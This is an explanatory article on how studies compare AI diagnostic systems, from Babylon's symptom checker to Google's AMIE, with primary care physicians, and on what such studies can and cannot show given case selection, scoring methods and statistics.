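# Comparing large language models with primary care physicians on diagnosis and consultation quality: what the studies can and cannot establish

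## What a comparison between an AI system and a physician consists of

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn to read and write from large amounts of text. Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly tested them on the work of a primary care physician, the doctor a patient sees first, who may be a general practitioner (GP), family doctor or general internist. In a typical study, such as Google's study of its conversational system AMIE, the AI and the physicians are given the same patient cases, usually invented, and the researchers score their diagnoses, their care plans and sometimes the manner of the consultation. In several studies, the AI scored as well as the physicians or better. How much such a result means depends on how the researchers designed the test and on what a primary care physician's job involves.

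### What primary care physicians do

*The European Definition of General Practice / Family Medicine* (Allen, Gay and colleagues, 2023) describes general practice as normally the first point of medical contact. GPs see illness early and in an "undifferentiated" state, meaning that no one has yet linked the complaint to a particular kind of disease, and they base their decisions on how common each illness is in the community. A GP's patient arrives with a cough or tiredness, whereas a cardiologist's patient usually arrives with suspected heart disease.

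Most such complaints go away. *Test of time* (Almond and Summerton, 2009) cites a cohort of 500 patients with common symptoms, of whom 70% had improved after two weeks and 60% of the rest after three months, or 88% in all. In 3% to 39% of consultations, the GP cannot explain the complaint after taking a history and examining the patient, according to *The effect of watchful waiting compared to immediate test ordering instructions*, a randomised trial. The hard part of the GP's job is finding the few unexplained complaints that are caused by physical disease, which the trial roughly estimates at fewer than 5%.

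Testing every patient with an unexplained complaint immediately is a poor way to find the few who have a disease. Suppose 50 of 1,000 such patients have a disease, and a blood test is right 90% of the time in both the sick and the well. It comes back positive in 45 of the sick and 95 of the well, so about two-thirds of the positives are false. If the doctor instead waits four weeks before testing, and 70% of the well recover in that time, 285 well patients remain along with the 50 sick. The test now gives 45 true positives and about 28 false ones, and the 665 people who recovered avoid it altogether. Irving and Holden (2013), in *The time-efficiency principle*, similarly argue that seeing a patient again is the best diagnostic strategy where serious disease is rare. Waiting works only if the delay is safe for patients with the disease and they come back.

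When a diagnosis is uncertain, GPs tell patients what to watch for and when to return, which British doctors call safety-netting. Russell, Boswell and colleagues (2024) analysed 90 recorded UK consultations in *How is diagnostic uncertainty communicated and managed in real world primary care*. One GP could not tell whether a shin that had turned red after a fall was inflamed or infected, so the GP pointed out the redness to the patient and asked them to notice whether it spread. In just over half of cases, GPs gave no timescale. Safety-netting is hard to assess in a test with one sitting and one right answer.

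### The chain from case to claim

Every comparison follows the same steps. Researchers choose cases. The AI system and the physician each obtain information about the patient and produce a diagnosis and a plan. Graders score these against an answer key, raters judge the consultation, an analyst turns the marks into a statistic, and someone bases a claim on it. A fault at any step affects the claim, and careful work in later steps does not repair it.

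The case of one 35-year-old man can illustrate the whole comparison. He appears in *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018), a study by the British company Babylon Health, and his opening words are "I've been sneezing and have a stuffy nose." His case is a vignette, a written description of a real or invented patient that serves as a test question. The writer started with a disease, allergic rhinitis (hay fever is the seasonal kind), and invented a patient to fit it. Problems at this stage lie more in the set of vignettes than in any single one. The set may include rare diseases and emergencies in proportions not found in any practice, or leave out people who have little wrong with them.

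The researchers also choose how each side gets its information. They can give both sides the full written case, or have each side question a patient-actor, a person who plays the patient from a script. In this man's script, an open question brings out that the sneezing comes every spring, with itchy eyes, and can be worse after he has been outdoors. Only a direct question brings out that he has no fever, and that Benadryl, an antihistamine, helps but makes him sleepy. A timed series of such consultations, with set marking criteria, is called an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a format that medical schools use to test students. With a written case, whoever writes it has already done part of the doctor's work by picking out the facts that matter. An actor may unintentionally tell one side more than the other.

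A crossover design controls for some of this. The same actor takes the same case to the AI and to a physician, in random order, so a difficult case or a talkative actor affects both. The order has to be random because actors get better at a part with practice.

Each side then writes a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the problem, and often a management plan covering tests, treatment, referral and follow-up. For the sneezing man, the list might be common cold, allergic rhinitis and sinusitis, in that order. The format of this step can favour one side. A GP who would normally examine the man, and see him again if the first remedy failed, may have to type a list about a stranger without being able to do either.

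The reference standard is the answer that the scorers treat as correct, here allergic rhinitis, because the vignette's author chose that diagnosis. Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which that answer appears among the first k entries of the list. The list above counts as wrong at k = 1 and correct at k = 3. Raising k can never lower a score, so a top-3 score for one side is not comparable with a top-1 score for the other. The reference standard may also be wrong. Shan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, reviewed 30 comparisons and found that the reference standards came from medical records and published case reports, from the people who wrote the cases, or from experienced specialists. Many real patients have no reference standard. *GPs´ decision-making* cites a study from general practice in which fewer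 than half of cases led to a certain diagnosis without further testing.

Raters score the qualities that an answer key cannot cover, such as whether a patient with sneezing got a clear explanation. Blinding keeps them from knowing whether a response came from the AI or a physician, but it fails when a response's length or style reveals its source. Blinded raters can also disagree widely about quality.

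The statistic a study reports depends partly on which cases were drawn. If a system gets 80 of 100 cases right, another hundred of the same kind would give a slightly different number. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repetitions of the study, 95% of such ranges would contain the true rate. For a proportion p in n independent cases, the usual approximation is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which for 80 out of 100 gives roughly 72% to 88%. Some papers omit the interval. It measures only the chance variation in which cases were drawn, though readers sometimes assume it also covers other faults, such as errors in the answer key.

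The last link, the claim, fails when its wording is wider than the test.

### Symptom checkers and the Babylon dispute

This kind of testing predates LLMs. In the 2010s it was done on online symptom checkers, which are websites and apps that take a person's symptoms and return possible diagnoses and advice on how urgently to seek care. *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015) tested 23 of them on 45 vignettes. The correct diagnosis was listed first in 34% of evaluations (95% confidence interval 31% to 37%) and among the first 20 in 58%. Advice on urgency was correct for 80% of the emergencies but only 33% of the cases that people could have treated at home, because the checkers tended to advise everyone to see a doctor.

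In 2016 the same group gave physicians the same kind of test. Harvard Medical School's *Doc Versus Machine* reports that 234 internists put the right diagnosis first 72% of the time, against 34% for the symptom checkers, and in the top three 84% of the time, against 51%. The gap was smaller for common and less acute illness, which is most of what a GP sees. According to *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, the 2015 procedure became the template for the field. Physicians agree on the right answer for each vignette, a researcher types the case in, and the score is the share of cases the program solves.

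Machines had tended to lose these comparisons, but in the summer of 2018 Babylon Health announced that its system had shown diagnostic ability "on-par with human doctors". *Babylon Health says AI abilities ‘on par with human doctors’* (Digital Health News, 2018) reported that the claim was based on a score of 81% on sample questions from the MRCGP, the final assessment for trainee GPs in the UK, where the average pass mark was 72%. The system, which was not an LLM, calculated the most likely diseases from the reported symptoms, using a network of diseases, risk factors and symptoms with probabilities attached.

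The claim is based on a study by Razzaki and colleagues. The system and seven hired GPs consulted with other GPs, who played patients from 100 vignettes, though each of the seven saw only 47 to 78 of them. The team also tested the system and three doctors on 30 of the 2015 vignettes.

| Measure | Babylon | GPs (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Right condition anywhere in the differential | 80.0% | 83.9% |
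| Share of listed conditions that were right | 44.4% | 43.6% |
| Urgency advice safe | 97.0% | 93.1% |
| Differential "okay" or better: independent judge | 83.0% | 90.4% |
| Differential "okay" or better: first in-house GP | 52.0% | 84.0% |
| Differential "okay" or better: second in-house GP | 53.0% | 71.1% |
| 2015 vignettes: right condition first | 70.0% | 75.3% |
| 2015 vignettes: right condition in top three | 96.7% | 90.3% |

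Razzaki and colleagues' word "comparable" is fair for the top three rows. It is harder to defend for the ratings, where all three blinded raters scored the average doctor higher. In the last two rows, whether the system or the doctors do better depends on k.

The most thorough criticism came within days from Enrico Coiera, a health informatics professor. In *Paper Review*, Coiera (2018) pointed out that the vignettes covered only conditions the system already modelled, while the doctors could not leave out conditions they were bad at diagnosing. Some of the GPs playing patients worked for Babylon. A person had to translate the patient's answers into terms the system recognised, and may have added medical judgement in doing so. Only one rater was independent, and nobody had run a statistical test. Coiera also noticed that Doctor B, who saw more vignettes than any other doctor (78), scored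 only 64.1% on the first measure. Without Doctor B, the GPs' averages rise to about 87% and 45% in the first two rows, and the doctors lead on both. Excluding a participant after seeing the results is also bad practice, and a lead of 45% to 44% is too small to matter, but a ranking that depends on including one locum is weak evidence that the system outperformed the doctors.

The exam score also had problems. Babylon's system got 13 of 15 questions right in one part of the exam and 27 of 36 in the other. The unweighted average of those two percentages is 81%, which is presumably where the headline figure came from. An answer counted as right if the correct condition was in the system's top three, but Coiera assumed that human candidates had to give a single answer. The questions also covered only diagnosis, and Razzaki and colleagues themselves wrote that the result did not show that the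 system could pass the whole exam.

Coiera went too far in likening the exercise to testing a program on its own training data. Razzaki and colleagues tested the system on diseases it already covered, but they kept the test vignettes separate from those used in development, so the cases were new to it.

In *Safety of patient-facing digital symptom checkers*, published in *The Lancet* in November 2018, Fraser, Coiera and Wong found no convincing evidence that Babylon's system could beat doctors "in any realistic situation" and thought it might do significantly worse, as Postelnicu reported in *Researchers question Babylon claims that its system beat doctors at RCGP exam*. The Royal College of General Practitioners had already gone further. ITPro's *Doctors reject AI chatbot that is 'more accurate than a GP'* quoted its vice chair, Martin Marshall: "No app or algorithm will be able to do what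 a GP does." No vignette study could have supported or refuted this prediction.

Two years later, Babylon's team published a journal version, *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* (Baker, Perov and colleagues, 2020), which added a confidence interval of 75.6% to 92.3% for the doctors' 83.9%. Babylon's 80.0% falls inside that interval, but so would a score several points lower. The same year a rival, Ada Health (2020), led a test of eight apps against GPs. Babylon's app had the right condition in its top three suggestions in 32% of cases, compared with 70.5% for Ada's app and 82.1% for the GPs. Some apps did not cover every kind of patient or condition in that test and did better once the researchers excluded those cases. In each study, the company in charge also got the better result for its product, so the 32% is no more a neutral measurement than Babylon's own 80%.

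### Three claims that headlines merge

In its reply to the *Lancet* letter, Babylon said that its chatbot had matched doctors "on specific primary care cases under test conditions", a much narrower claim than "on-par with human doctors". Razzaki and colleagues had also cautioned that their results "cannot be directly interpreted with respect to real-world accuracy and safety".

A headline about AI and doctors can mean that the AI scored higher on a test, that it would do better in a clinic, or that patients would be better off if it were used. These claims differ for a man with allergic rhinitis who takes Benadryl for his sneezing and is sleepy as a result. The AI scores higher on the test if it ranks allergic rhinitis first and the physician ranks it second. To do better in a clinic, it would have to identify his condition among real patients with blocked noses, who describe their symptoms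 badly and may have two things wrong at once, and it would have to notice when one of them failed to improve. The man is better off only if something changes for him, and a correct diagnosis followed by advice to keep taking Benadryl would leave him just as sleepy.

Each claim needs a different kind of study, and for a long time nearly all the evidence came from the first kind. None of the 30 comparisons that Shan and colleagues reviewed in April 2025 involved an LLM in the live diagnosis of a patient, and the reviewers judged 20 of them to be at high risk of bias.

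Coverage still moves from claims about diagnostic accuracy to claims about patient outcomes. Elizabeth Nolan Brown, writing in the August/September 2026 issue of the magazine Reason, reported that OpenAI's o1 model included the right diagnosis in 78% of a set of case studies, against about 30% for physicians, and also beat two doctors on emergency room cases. She concluded that such models could assist doctors and "perhaps even produce better patient outcomes". The "perhaps" is warranted, because every o1 figure in the article is a score for a diagnosis or a proposed next step, and none measures what happened to a patient.

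## One full study, step by step: Google's AMIE and twenty primary care physicians

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research system that Google built to interview patients by text chat, suggest diagnoses and propose a plan. In January 2024, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) reported that AMIE had outperformed 20 primary care physicians in simulated consultations. Nature published a revised version, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), in April 2025. For this version, the team responded to a referee's criticism by adding ten scenarios and having three specialists judge each consultation instead of one. Alphabet, Google's parent company, paid for the study and employed all of its authors.

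AMIE's base model was PaLM 2, which Google released in 2023 and has since replaced with several newer generations. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of AMIE built on Gemini 3 models. The original scores are therefore a poor guide to what such a system can do today. The study's design matters more than its scores, because later studies reuse much of it and a stronger model wouldn't fix weaknesses in the test.

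### How Google trained AMIE

PaLM 2 was a general-purpose model, so the team trained it further on medical material. The material included 11,450 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and about 89,000 transcripts of real visits to American clinicians. The transcripts were messy and covered only 168 conditions and reasons for a visit, so in each round of training the team also had AMIE generate 11,686 practice consultations on 5,230 conditions. AMIE played the patient, the doctor, a moderator who decided when the conversation was over, and a critic who knew the right diagnosis and told the doctor how to improve. The doctor then restarted the consultation with the same patient.

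The supplement to *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* gives an example of a woman with carpal tunnel syndrome and a numb hand. The critic recommended reassuring her early and suggested saying, "These are concerning symptoms, but we'll work together to figure this out." The doctor used that sentence word for word on the next attempt. The team then trained AMIE on the improved conversations.

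Before the study, AMIE had thus been trained on a task very close to the test, a text chat of about 20 turns that ends in a diagnosis. The critic's instructions also included empathy and professionalism, which the raters would later score. Training a system for its task is legitimate, but the physicians had only two practice sessions with the chat interface, and Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians might have done better with proper training.

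Before each reply, AMIE also went through several steps that the patient did not see. It summarised the information it had, wrote a provisional differential diagnosis and noted what was missing. It then drafted a reply and revised it to fix any factual errors, repetition or lack of empathy.

### The consultations

A laboratory in Canada that prepares OSCEs supplied 70 of the 159 scenarios, and another in India supplied 75. The other 14 were sample cases from the website of the MRCP(UK), a British exam for hospital doctors. Each scenario came with a correct diagnosis and a list of acceptable alternatives. Google's team told the laboratories to favour conditions common in primary care and suitable for a text consultation, but left the choice to them so that nobody developing AMIE would know the cases.

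Ten of the 20 physicians worked in Canada and ten in India, and they had a median of seven years' experience since finishing their training. The 20 patient-actors, also split between the two countries, were medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners. An actor played each scenario twice in random order, once with AMIE and once with a physician in the same country, and each consultation lasted at most 20 minutes. Each physician did about eight consultations.

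Both AMIE and the physicians had instructions not to reveal who they were or whether they were human, and the team delayed AMIE's replies so that their speed would not give it away. The blinding was probably still weak. In the peer review file for *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, the referee Peter Szolovits pointed out that the team could have asked the actors to guess whether they were talking to AMIE or a physician. The team replied that it had not tried to make AMIE pass for a human and expected that the actors would often have guessed correctly.

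After each chat, AMIE or the physician wrote a differential diagnosis of three to ten conditions and a management plan. The plan had to state whether the patient needed a video or in-person appointment. For each scenario, three specialists from a pool of 33, matched by specialty and region, then read both consultations in random order and judged the results. They could see the answer key.

The team published both conversations for one of the British cases. Patricia Wilson is a 45-year-old smoker who felt pressure in her chest for 20 minutes while walking home after lunch. According to the answer key, she probably has angina or a kind of heart attack. The physician asked more questions than AMIE did and found out about her nausea, which never came up in AMIE's chat. Both considered a heart problem the most likely diagnosis. The physician told her to go to the emergency room if the pain came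 back, but AMIE told her to be seen immediately even though the pain had stopped, explained why, and described the tests she would need. AMIE's advice was better, since pain like this can mean a heart attack even after it has gone.

The same two conversations show how much the medical history a doctor hears can depend on the actor. When the physician asked what medical conditions she had, the actor said only that she took vitamins and no prescribed medicines. When AMIE asked nearly the same question, the actor mentioned gallstones, an operation for varicose veins and an old pneumonia. The gallstones were relevant because the answer key lists biliary disease as an alternative explanation for the pain, although the physician included it among the possible diagnoses without hearing about them.

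### Diagnostic accuracy

A list counted as correct if at least two of the three specialists thought it contained the right diagnosis or something closely related. By this measure, AMIE's top-k accuracy was higher than the physicians' at every k from 1 to 10.

It is hard to say how much higher, because Tu and colleagues plot the accuracies as curves without printing the percentages. They do print P values. A P value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two sides were equally good. The team calculated it with a bootstrap, drawing 159 scenarios at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and doing this 10,000 times to see how much the gap varies by chance. After a correction for multiple comparisons, P was 0.0017 at k = 1 and no more than 0.0003 at any higher k. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for AMIE's lead, but these values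 do not measure its size, because a small gap can also produce a tiny P value if there are enough cases.

AMIE's lead was uneven across specialties. In the table, values below 0.05 count as statistically significant.

| Specialty | Scenarios | P at k = 1 | P at k = 3 | P at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory | 32 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.0006 |
| Internal medicine | 16 | 0.0016 | 0.0216 | 0.0013 |
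| Neurology | 32 | 0.2822 | 0.1655 | 0.0492 |
| Cardiology | 31 | 0.0911 | 0.0637 | 0.0929 |
| Gastroenterology | 33 | 0.4533 | 0.1735 | 0.1735 |
| Obstetrics, gynaecology and urology | 15 | 0.2850 | 0.1432 | 0.1432 |

AMIE's lead was significant at every k only in respiratory and internal medicine. In obstetrics, gynaecology and urology it did worse than the physicians, though not significantly. Each specialty group had few cases, so a real difference may not have reached significance.

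Another reason for some caution about the internal medicine result is that 14 of those 16 scenarios were the British exam samples, which anyone can download and which may have been in PaLM 2's original training data. The team confirmed that the test cases did not overlap with a set of 191 exam questions used to train AMIE, but that does not rule out their presence in the earlier data. There is no evidence that they were there, and this could not explain the lead in respiratory medicine, where the scenarios came from the two laboratories.

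The specialty results also changed between the two versions of the paper. In the preprint, AMIE matched or beat the physicians in every specialty, with its largest gains in respiratory and cardiovascular cases. In the Nature version, internal medicine replaced cardiology among the largest gains, and AMIE trailed in obstetrics, gynaecology and urology. That group had the same 15 scenarios both times, so the reversal presumably came from using three specialists to judge each case instead of one. AMIE's overall lead remained after the change and held in each country separately, which makes it much more reliable than the ranking of specialties.

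### Ratings of the consultation and the plan

The specialists rated each consultation and plan on 32 points, such as how well AMIE or the physician took a medication history, how clear the explanations were and whether the treatment was appropriate. AMIE did significantly better on 30. The patient-actors answered 26 questions on matters such as politeness, listening and trust, and AMIE did significantly better on 25. The counts were 28 and 24 in the preprint.

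The specialists saw no significant difference on two points. One was whether the doctor made the right decision about referring the patient for a video or in-person appointment. In a chat service this may be the most important decision, since it determines who gets a physical examination. The other was whether the doctor avoided inventing facts, a well-known weakness of LLMs. The actors saw no significant difference on whether the doctor acknowledged mistakes, a question that applied in only 46 of the 159 scenarios. Tu and colleagues call AMIE "non-inferior" on these three points. The term normally means no worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, but they give no margin.

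Counting points also overstates the result, because many of them overlap. On five of the 32 points, the specialists rated whether the doctor explained things accurately, clearly, comprehensively, professionally and with structure. A long, well-organised message is likely to do well on all five. AMIE's messages were longer and better structured than the physicians', and Tu and colleagues suggest that this may have made AMIE seem to have spent more time on them. The specialists did prefer AMIE's consultations, but its higher ratings on 30 of the 32 points are closer to one broad preference than to 30 separate findings.

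### Where the lead came from

AMIE may have made better diagnoses because it asked better questions or because it made better use of the answers. To find out which, the team had AMIE write a second differential diagnosis for each scenario from the transcript of the physician's conversation.

Write A(reader, transcript) for the accuracy of a list that a given reader produces from a given transcript. AMIE's total lead can then be split in two:

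A(AMIE, AMIE) − A(physician, physician) = [A(AMIE, AMIE) − A(AMIE, physician)] + [A(AMIE, physician) − A(physician, physician)]

The first comparison measures how well each side gathered information, because the same reader works from different transcripts. The second measures interpretation by having different readers work from the same transcript.

AMIE's diagnoses were about as accurate from the physicians' transcripts as from its own (P = 0.49 at every k), so the first bracket is close to zero. Both sets of AMIE's lists were more accurate than the physicians' lists. Tu and colleagues concluded that AMIE was about as good as the physicians at gathering information but better at interpreting it. Consistent with this, the actors gave both sides a similar number of words over a similar number of turns, and AMIE could produce an accurate differential from the first ten turns of either side's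 conversation.

The conclusion's first assumption, that a transcript contains only what the patient revealed, is wrong. The transcript also includes the physician's questions, which reveal some of the physician's thinking. Patricia Wilson's physician asked whether exertion made the pain worse and whether heart attacks ran in her family, so a reader can tell that the physician suspected a heart problem. Some of the interpretation credited to AMIE may therefore have been the physicians' own.

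It also assumes that the physicians wrote down every condition they had in mind. They listed 5.4 conditions on average, while AMIE listed ten, so a physician might have considered the right diagnosis and left it out. In this experiment, another model based on PaLM 2 scored the lists instead of the specialists, and AMIE's lead over the physicians was not significant at k = 1, 2 or 3. It became significant only at k = 4, where some of the physicians' lists had already ended. The specialists' scores are better evidence that AMIE interpreted the information better, because AMIE led even at k = 1 in them, and its lead held when the team cut its lists to the length of the physicians'.

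A third assumption is that no significant difference means no difference. Suppose, for illustration, that one of AMIE's two lists for the same patient was right and the other wrong in 20% of the 159 scenarios. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy would then be about ±1.96 × √(0.20/159), or ±7 percentage points. This suggests that one side could have been several points better at gathering information without the test detecting it.

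The team did not test the fourth combination, in which physicians write a differential from AMIE's transcripts. That test would have shown whether AMIE's questions elicit the information a human doctor needs. Without it, the experiment measures only how useful each conversation was to AMIE.

The actors probably also made it easier than usual to gather information. They knew medicine and had a script, and Tu and colleagues accept that the actors may have described their symptoms in more detail and better order than real patients do. If almost any sensible set of questions brings out the key facts, AMIE and the physicians will look equally good at asking them. So the study gives fairly good evidence that AMIE was better at turning a clear history into a list of diagnoses, but much weaker evidence that it was as good as a physician at getting that history from a patient.

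### The limits of the test

Of the study's limitations, Tu and colleagues stress the text chat most. Physicians are more used to consulting by phone or video, and tend to write to patients about things like repeat prescriptions and test results. Tu and colleagues accept that the lack of voice and body language may have put the physicians at an unfair disadvantage. When Nagda and colleagues let physicians talk to the actors by video instead of text, the actors preferred the physicians to AMIE for building rapport. AMIE was a different system by then, so the format may not be the only reason. In the original study, AMIE diagnosed about as accurately from the physicians' chats as from its own, so the format may have hurt the physicians' communication ratings more than their diagnoses.

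One referee wrote that well over 80% of the work of assessing new symptoms in primary care is ruling disease out, and called the assumption that every patient has a disease the study's greatest limitation. The team responded by adding ten scenarios in which most patients had no new disease, such as a patient whose constipation had already cleared up. AMIE again seemed to do better than the physicians, but with ten cases the difference was not significant. The supplement lists one of the ten as "Hypoglycemia from missing insulin intake". Missing insulin raises blood sugar, so either the list or the scenario must contain a mistake. Even with the additions, only 12 of the 159 patients had no disease by the team's own count.

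The study left out children and psychiatric patients, who make up a good part of a GP's work. It also did not test how AMIE or the physicians handle patients with several illnesses, follow a patient over time or respond to test results as they come in. The actors who played the patients were not ill, and although the supplement describes them as lay participants, they were medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners. Their view of a consultation may differ from that of a worried patient. Google has since tried AMIE with real patients, in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026).

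In response to the same referee, the team tested how accurately AMIE diagnoses patients who are harder to interview. It had a language model play each of the 159 patients in seven ways. AMIE's accuracy held up when the patient was chatty or a worrier, and fell somewhat when the patient was rude, easily offended or exaggerating. It fell most, and at every k, when the patient spoke poor English. Some loss was inevitable, because the team had instructed the model playing this patient that it could not explain its condition properly. The physicians did not interview these simulated patients, so nobody knows whether they would have done better by text. In a clinic, though, they could have called an interpreter or asked the patient to point to where it hurt.

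## Which cases are used

In AMIE's study, Patricia Wilson's chest pain suggested a heart problem. Most chest pain in general practice has another cause. *Causes of chest pain in primary care* (Haasenritter, Biroga and colleagues, 2015) reviewed studies of patients who saw a primary care doctor about chest pain. In the more reliable studies, 1.5% to 3.6% of patients had a heart attack or unstable angina, and 24.5% to 49.8% had chest wall pain. In an earlier review by the same team, mostly of hospital and emergency department studies, the median share with a heart attack or unstable angina was 37%. Researchers could draw chest pain cases from either group of patients, and a doctor or AI that does well on one set may do badly on the other.

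### What patients bring to primary care

Much of a GP's work involves no difficult diagnosis. *Changes in the top 25 reasons for primary care visits* lists the most common billing codes in one region of Canada in 2019. Anxiety came first with 6.5% of visits, followed by diabetes (6.2%), high blood pressure (5.8%), routine health checks (4.5%) and the common cold (3.3%). *Time-motion study in primary health care in moldova* covers 2,677 consultations with family doctors, of which 1,037 were for new symptoms, 755 were for a review of treatment and six were emergencies. In *Work Content of General Practitioners in Beijing, China*, prescriptions for chronic conditions made up 38.9% of patients' reasons for visiting.

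A patient with a new symptom may never be diagnosed with a disease. Lehto, Kauppila and colleagues (2024), in *Symptomatic diagnoses in primary care*, counted 503,001 diagnoses in the Finnish city of Vantaa and found that 13.5% named only a symptom, such as a cough or abdominal pain. They think the true share is higher, partly because GPs recorded no diagnosis for almost 10% of patients. They also cite a Danish figure of about one third, from a classification that counts more complaints as symptoms. A test scored by top-k accuracy can't include these patients, because they have no diagnosed disease to compare the answers with.

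### Where test cases come from

Each of the usual sources distorts the mix in its own way.

| Source of cases | Too many | Too few |
|---|---|---|
| Examination scenarios | Typical presentations of one clear disease | Minor, passing and unexplained complaints |
| Published case reports | Rare diseases and strange presentations | Common conditions |
| Invented or AI-written cases | Patients who fit the textbook | Vague stories and irrelevant details |
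| Locally written vignettes | Problems that local clinicians consider important | Problems the writers did not think of |
| Consecutive real patients | Common and mild conditions | Rare emergencies, and people who never reach that clinic |

The source material for an invented case affects what the case can test. For *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Google's team compared a later version of AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 scenarios. The writers based these on decisions discussed in two sets of British clinical guidance, and this version of AMIE consulted guidelines as it reasoned. The scenarios were therefore a good test of whether AMIE could apply guidance, but they overrepresented patients whose problems the guidance covers. AI-written cases, such as the synthetic patients in a Polish study, carry the further risk that the model writing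 a case and the model answering it may have learned the same simplified picture of the disease.

Locally written vignettes, like those from Kenya, can include the area's diseases and treatments, which an American exam may leave out, but someone still has to choose which patients to describe.

Consecutive real patients come closest to ordinary practice, but serious disease is so rare among them that they are expensive to study. *The differential diagnosis of tiredness* (Stadje, Dornieden and colleagues, 2016) reports that 0.6% of tired primary care patients have cancer. At that rate, researchers would need about 8,300 tired patients to include 50 with cancer, which helps explain why they write vignettes instead. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* reviews studies on judging how urgently a person needs care. Of the four LLM studies it covers,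 three used invented vignettes, one used real cases retrospectively, and none let patients type in their own symptoms.

### How the mix can reverse a result

A test score is an average over the cases in the test. If a share p of the patients have a disease, and a doctor or AI is right in a share a of those cases and a share b of the others, then:

overall accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × b

A hypothetical AI might be right in 80% of cases with disease and 60% of cases without it, and a hypothetical physician in 65% and 85%. The AI would be better than the physician at recognising disease but worse at recognising its absence.

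| Share of patients with a disease | AI | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 78.8% | 66.2% |
| 62.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| 20% | 64.0% | 81.0% |

The first row is close to the mix of cases in AMIE's study, even with the ten scenarios that the team added. The AI leads by almost 13 points in that row and trails by 17 in the last, although neither side's ability changes between rows. The AI leads only when more than 62.5% of patients have a disease. A headline based on the first row would therefore be wrong about a clinic where one patient in five has a disease, even though it would describe the test correctly.

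The choice of cases can change whether LLMs or people score higher. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* (Kopka, Napierala and colleagues, 2024) compared two sets of 45 vignettes used to test advice on urgency. The first, published by Semigran and colleagues in 2015, has equal numbers of emergencies, cases for a non-urgent appointment and cases that people can treat at home. The second was a sample of posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors about their symptoms. On the 2015 set, members of the public chose the right level of urgency 60.9% of the time and five LLMs from 2023 did so 57.8% of the time. On the Reddit set, the public scored 62.4% and the LLMs 67.6%.

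The mix of urgency levels accounts for nearly all of this reversal. The percentages Kopka and colleagues report for each level imply that the Reddit set had 2 emergencies, 30 cases for a non-urgent appointment and 13 for home treatment. If the public and the LLMs had kept their success rates from the 2015 set at each level, they would have scored 62.1% and 67.0% on the Reddit set. The LLMs gained because they advised a non-urgent appointment in nearly every case, which was right for 30 of the 45. They recognised only 6% of the cases that needed no doctor.

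The ranking of symptom checkers changed as well. Drugs.com fell from first to joint seventh, and NHS 111 rose from eighth to joint first.

Reweighting a score in this way assumes that success within each group stays the same when the proportions change, which is only roughly true. Haasenritter and colleagues cite evidence that how well a patient's history identifies heart disease varies with how common the disease is. One likely reason is that patients who reach a hospital tend to have more obvious disease.

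*Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* (Seidel, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) presents test cases that come with weights. The team took a random sample of 50,000 from the 3.2 million assessments that Germany's on-call medical service and its joint desks with emergency departments recorded in a year. A program grouped similar patients, and an LLM wrote one vignette for each of 514 groups. Each vignette has a weight w, the number of patients in its group. If x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the estimated accuracy is Σwx / Σw. Grouping avoids many of the near-duplicates that a random sample of 514 patients would contain. The team also kept small groups made up entirely of emergencies, because a random sample could miss rare ones. Doctors still have to review the vignettes, and women are overrepresented in them. People who contact an on-call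 service are also not representative of a GP's patients, so a study of ordinary practice would need its own weights.

### What over-diagnosis costs

Overall accuracy treats a missed cancer and a needless cancer scare as equal mistakes. To separate them, researchers use the positive predictive value, the share of positive findings that are correct. If s is the share of sick patients whom a doctor or AI identifies, f is the share of well patients wrongly flagged as sick, and p is again the share with the disease, then:

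positive predictive value = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose the AI and physician from the example above look for cancer in 10,000 tired patients. At the rate Stadje and colleagues found, 60 of these patients have it. The AI identifies 80% of those 60 and wrongly flags 40% of the patients without cancer, while the physician identifies 65% and wrongly flags 15%.

| | AI | Physician |
|---|---|---|
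| Cancers found, out of 60 | 48 | 39 |
| False alarms, out of 9,940 | 3,976 | 1,491 |
| Positive predictive value | 1.2% | 2.5% |

The AI finds nine more cancers and raises 2,485 more false alarms, or about 276 for each extra cancer. That may be worthwhile if an alarm leads to a second appointment and a cheap blood test. It isn't if every alarm leads to a scan, because scans find harmless abnormalities that need further tests, and people with cancer would wait behind thousands of people without it. A test in which 94% of the patients had cancer would hide this problem, because 97% of the same AI's alarms would be correct.

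A doctor may not act on a cancer listed eighth in a differential diagnosis. But if the cancer is the correct diagnosis, top-10 accuracy gives the list full credit and deducts nothing for the nine wrong entries. The measure therefore rewards long lists of serious possibilities, whether or not they would help a patient.

### The 302 difficult cases

*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known result on difficult cases. Google's team tested a version of AMIE on 302 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2013 and 2023. The cases come from conferences at Massachusetts General Hospital where an expert tries to work out a patient's diagnosis from the history and first test results. Twenty American internists also read the cases and listed up to ten diagnoses, at first without books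 or the internet. AMIE's list contained the right diagnosis in 59.1% of cases, compared with 33.6% for the unassisted physicians' lists. AMIE put the right diagnosis first in 29.2% of cases, and the physicians did so in 15.9%. The physicians could also see images and tables, while AMIE had only the text.

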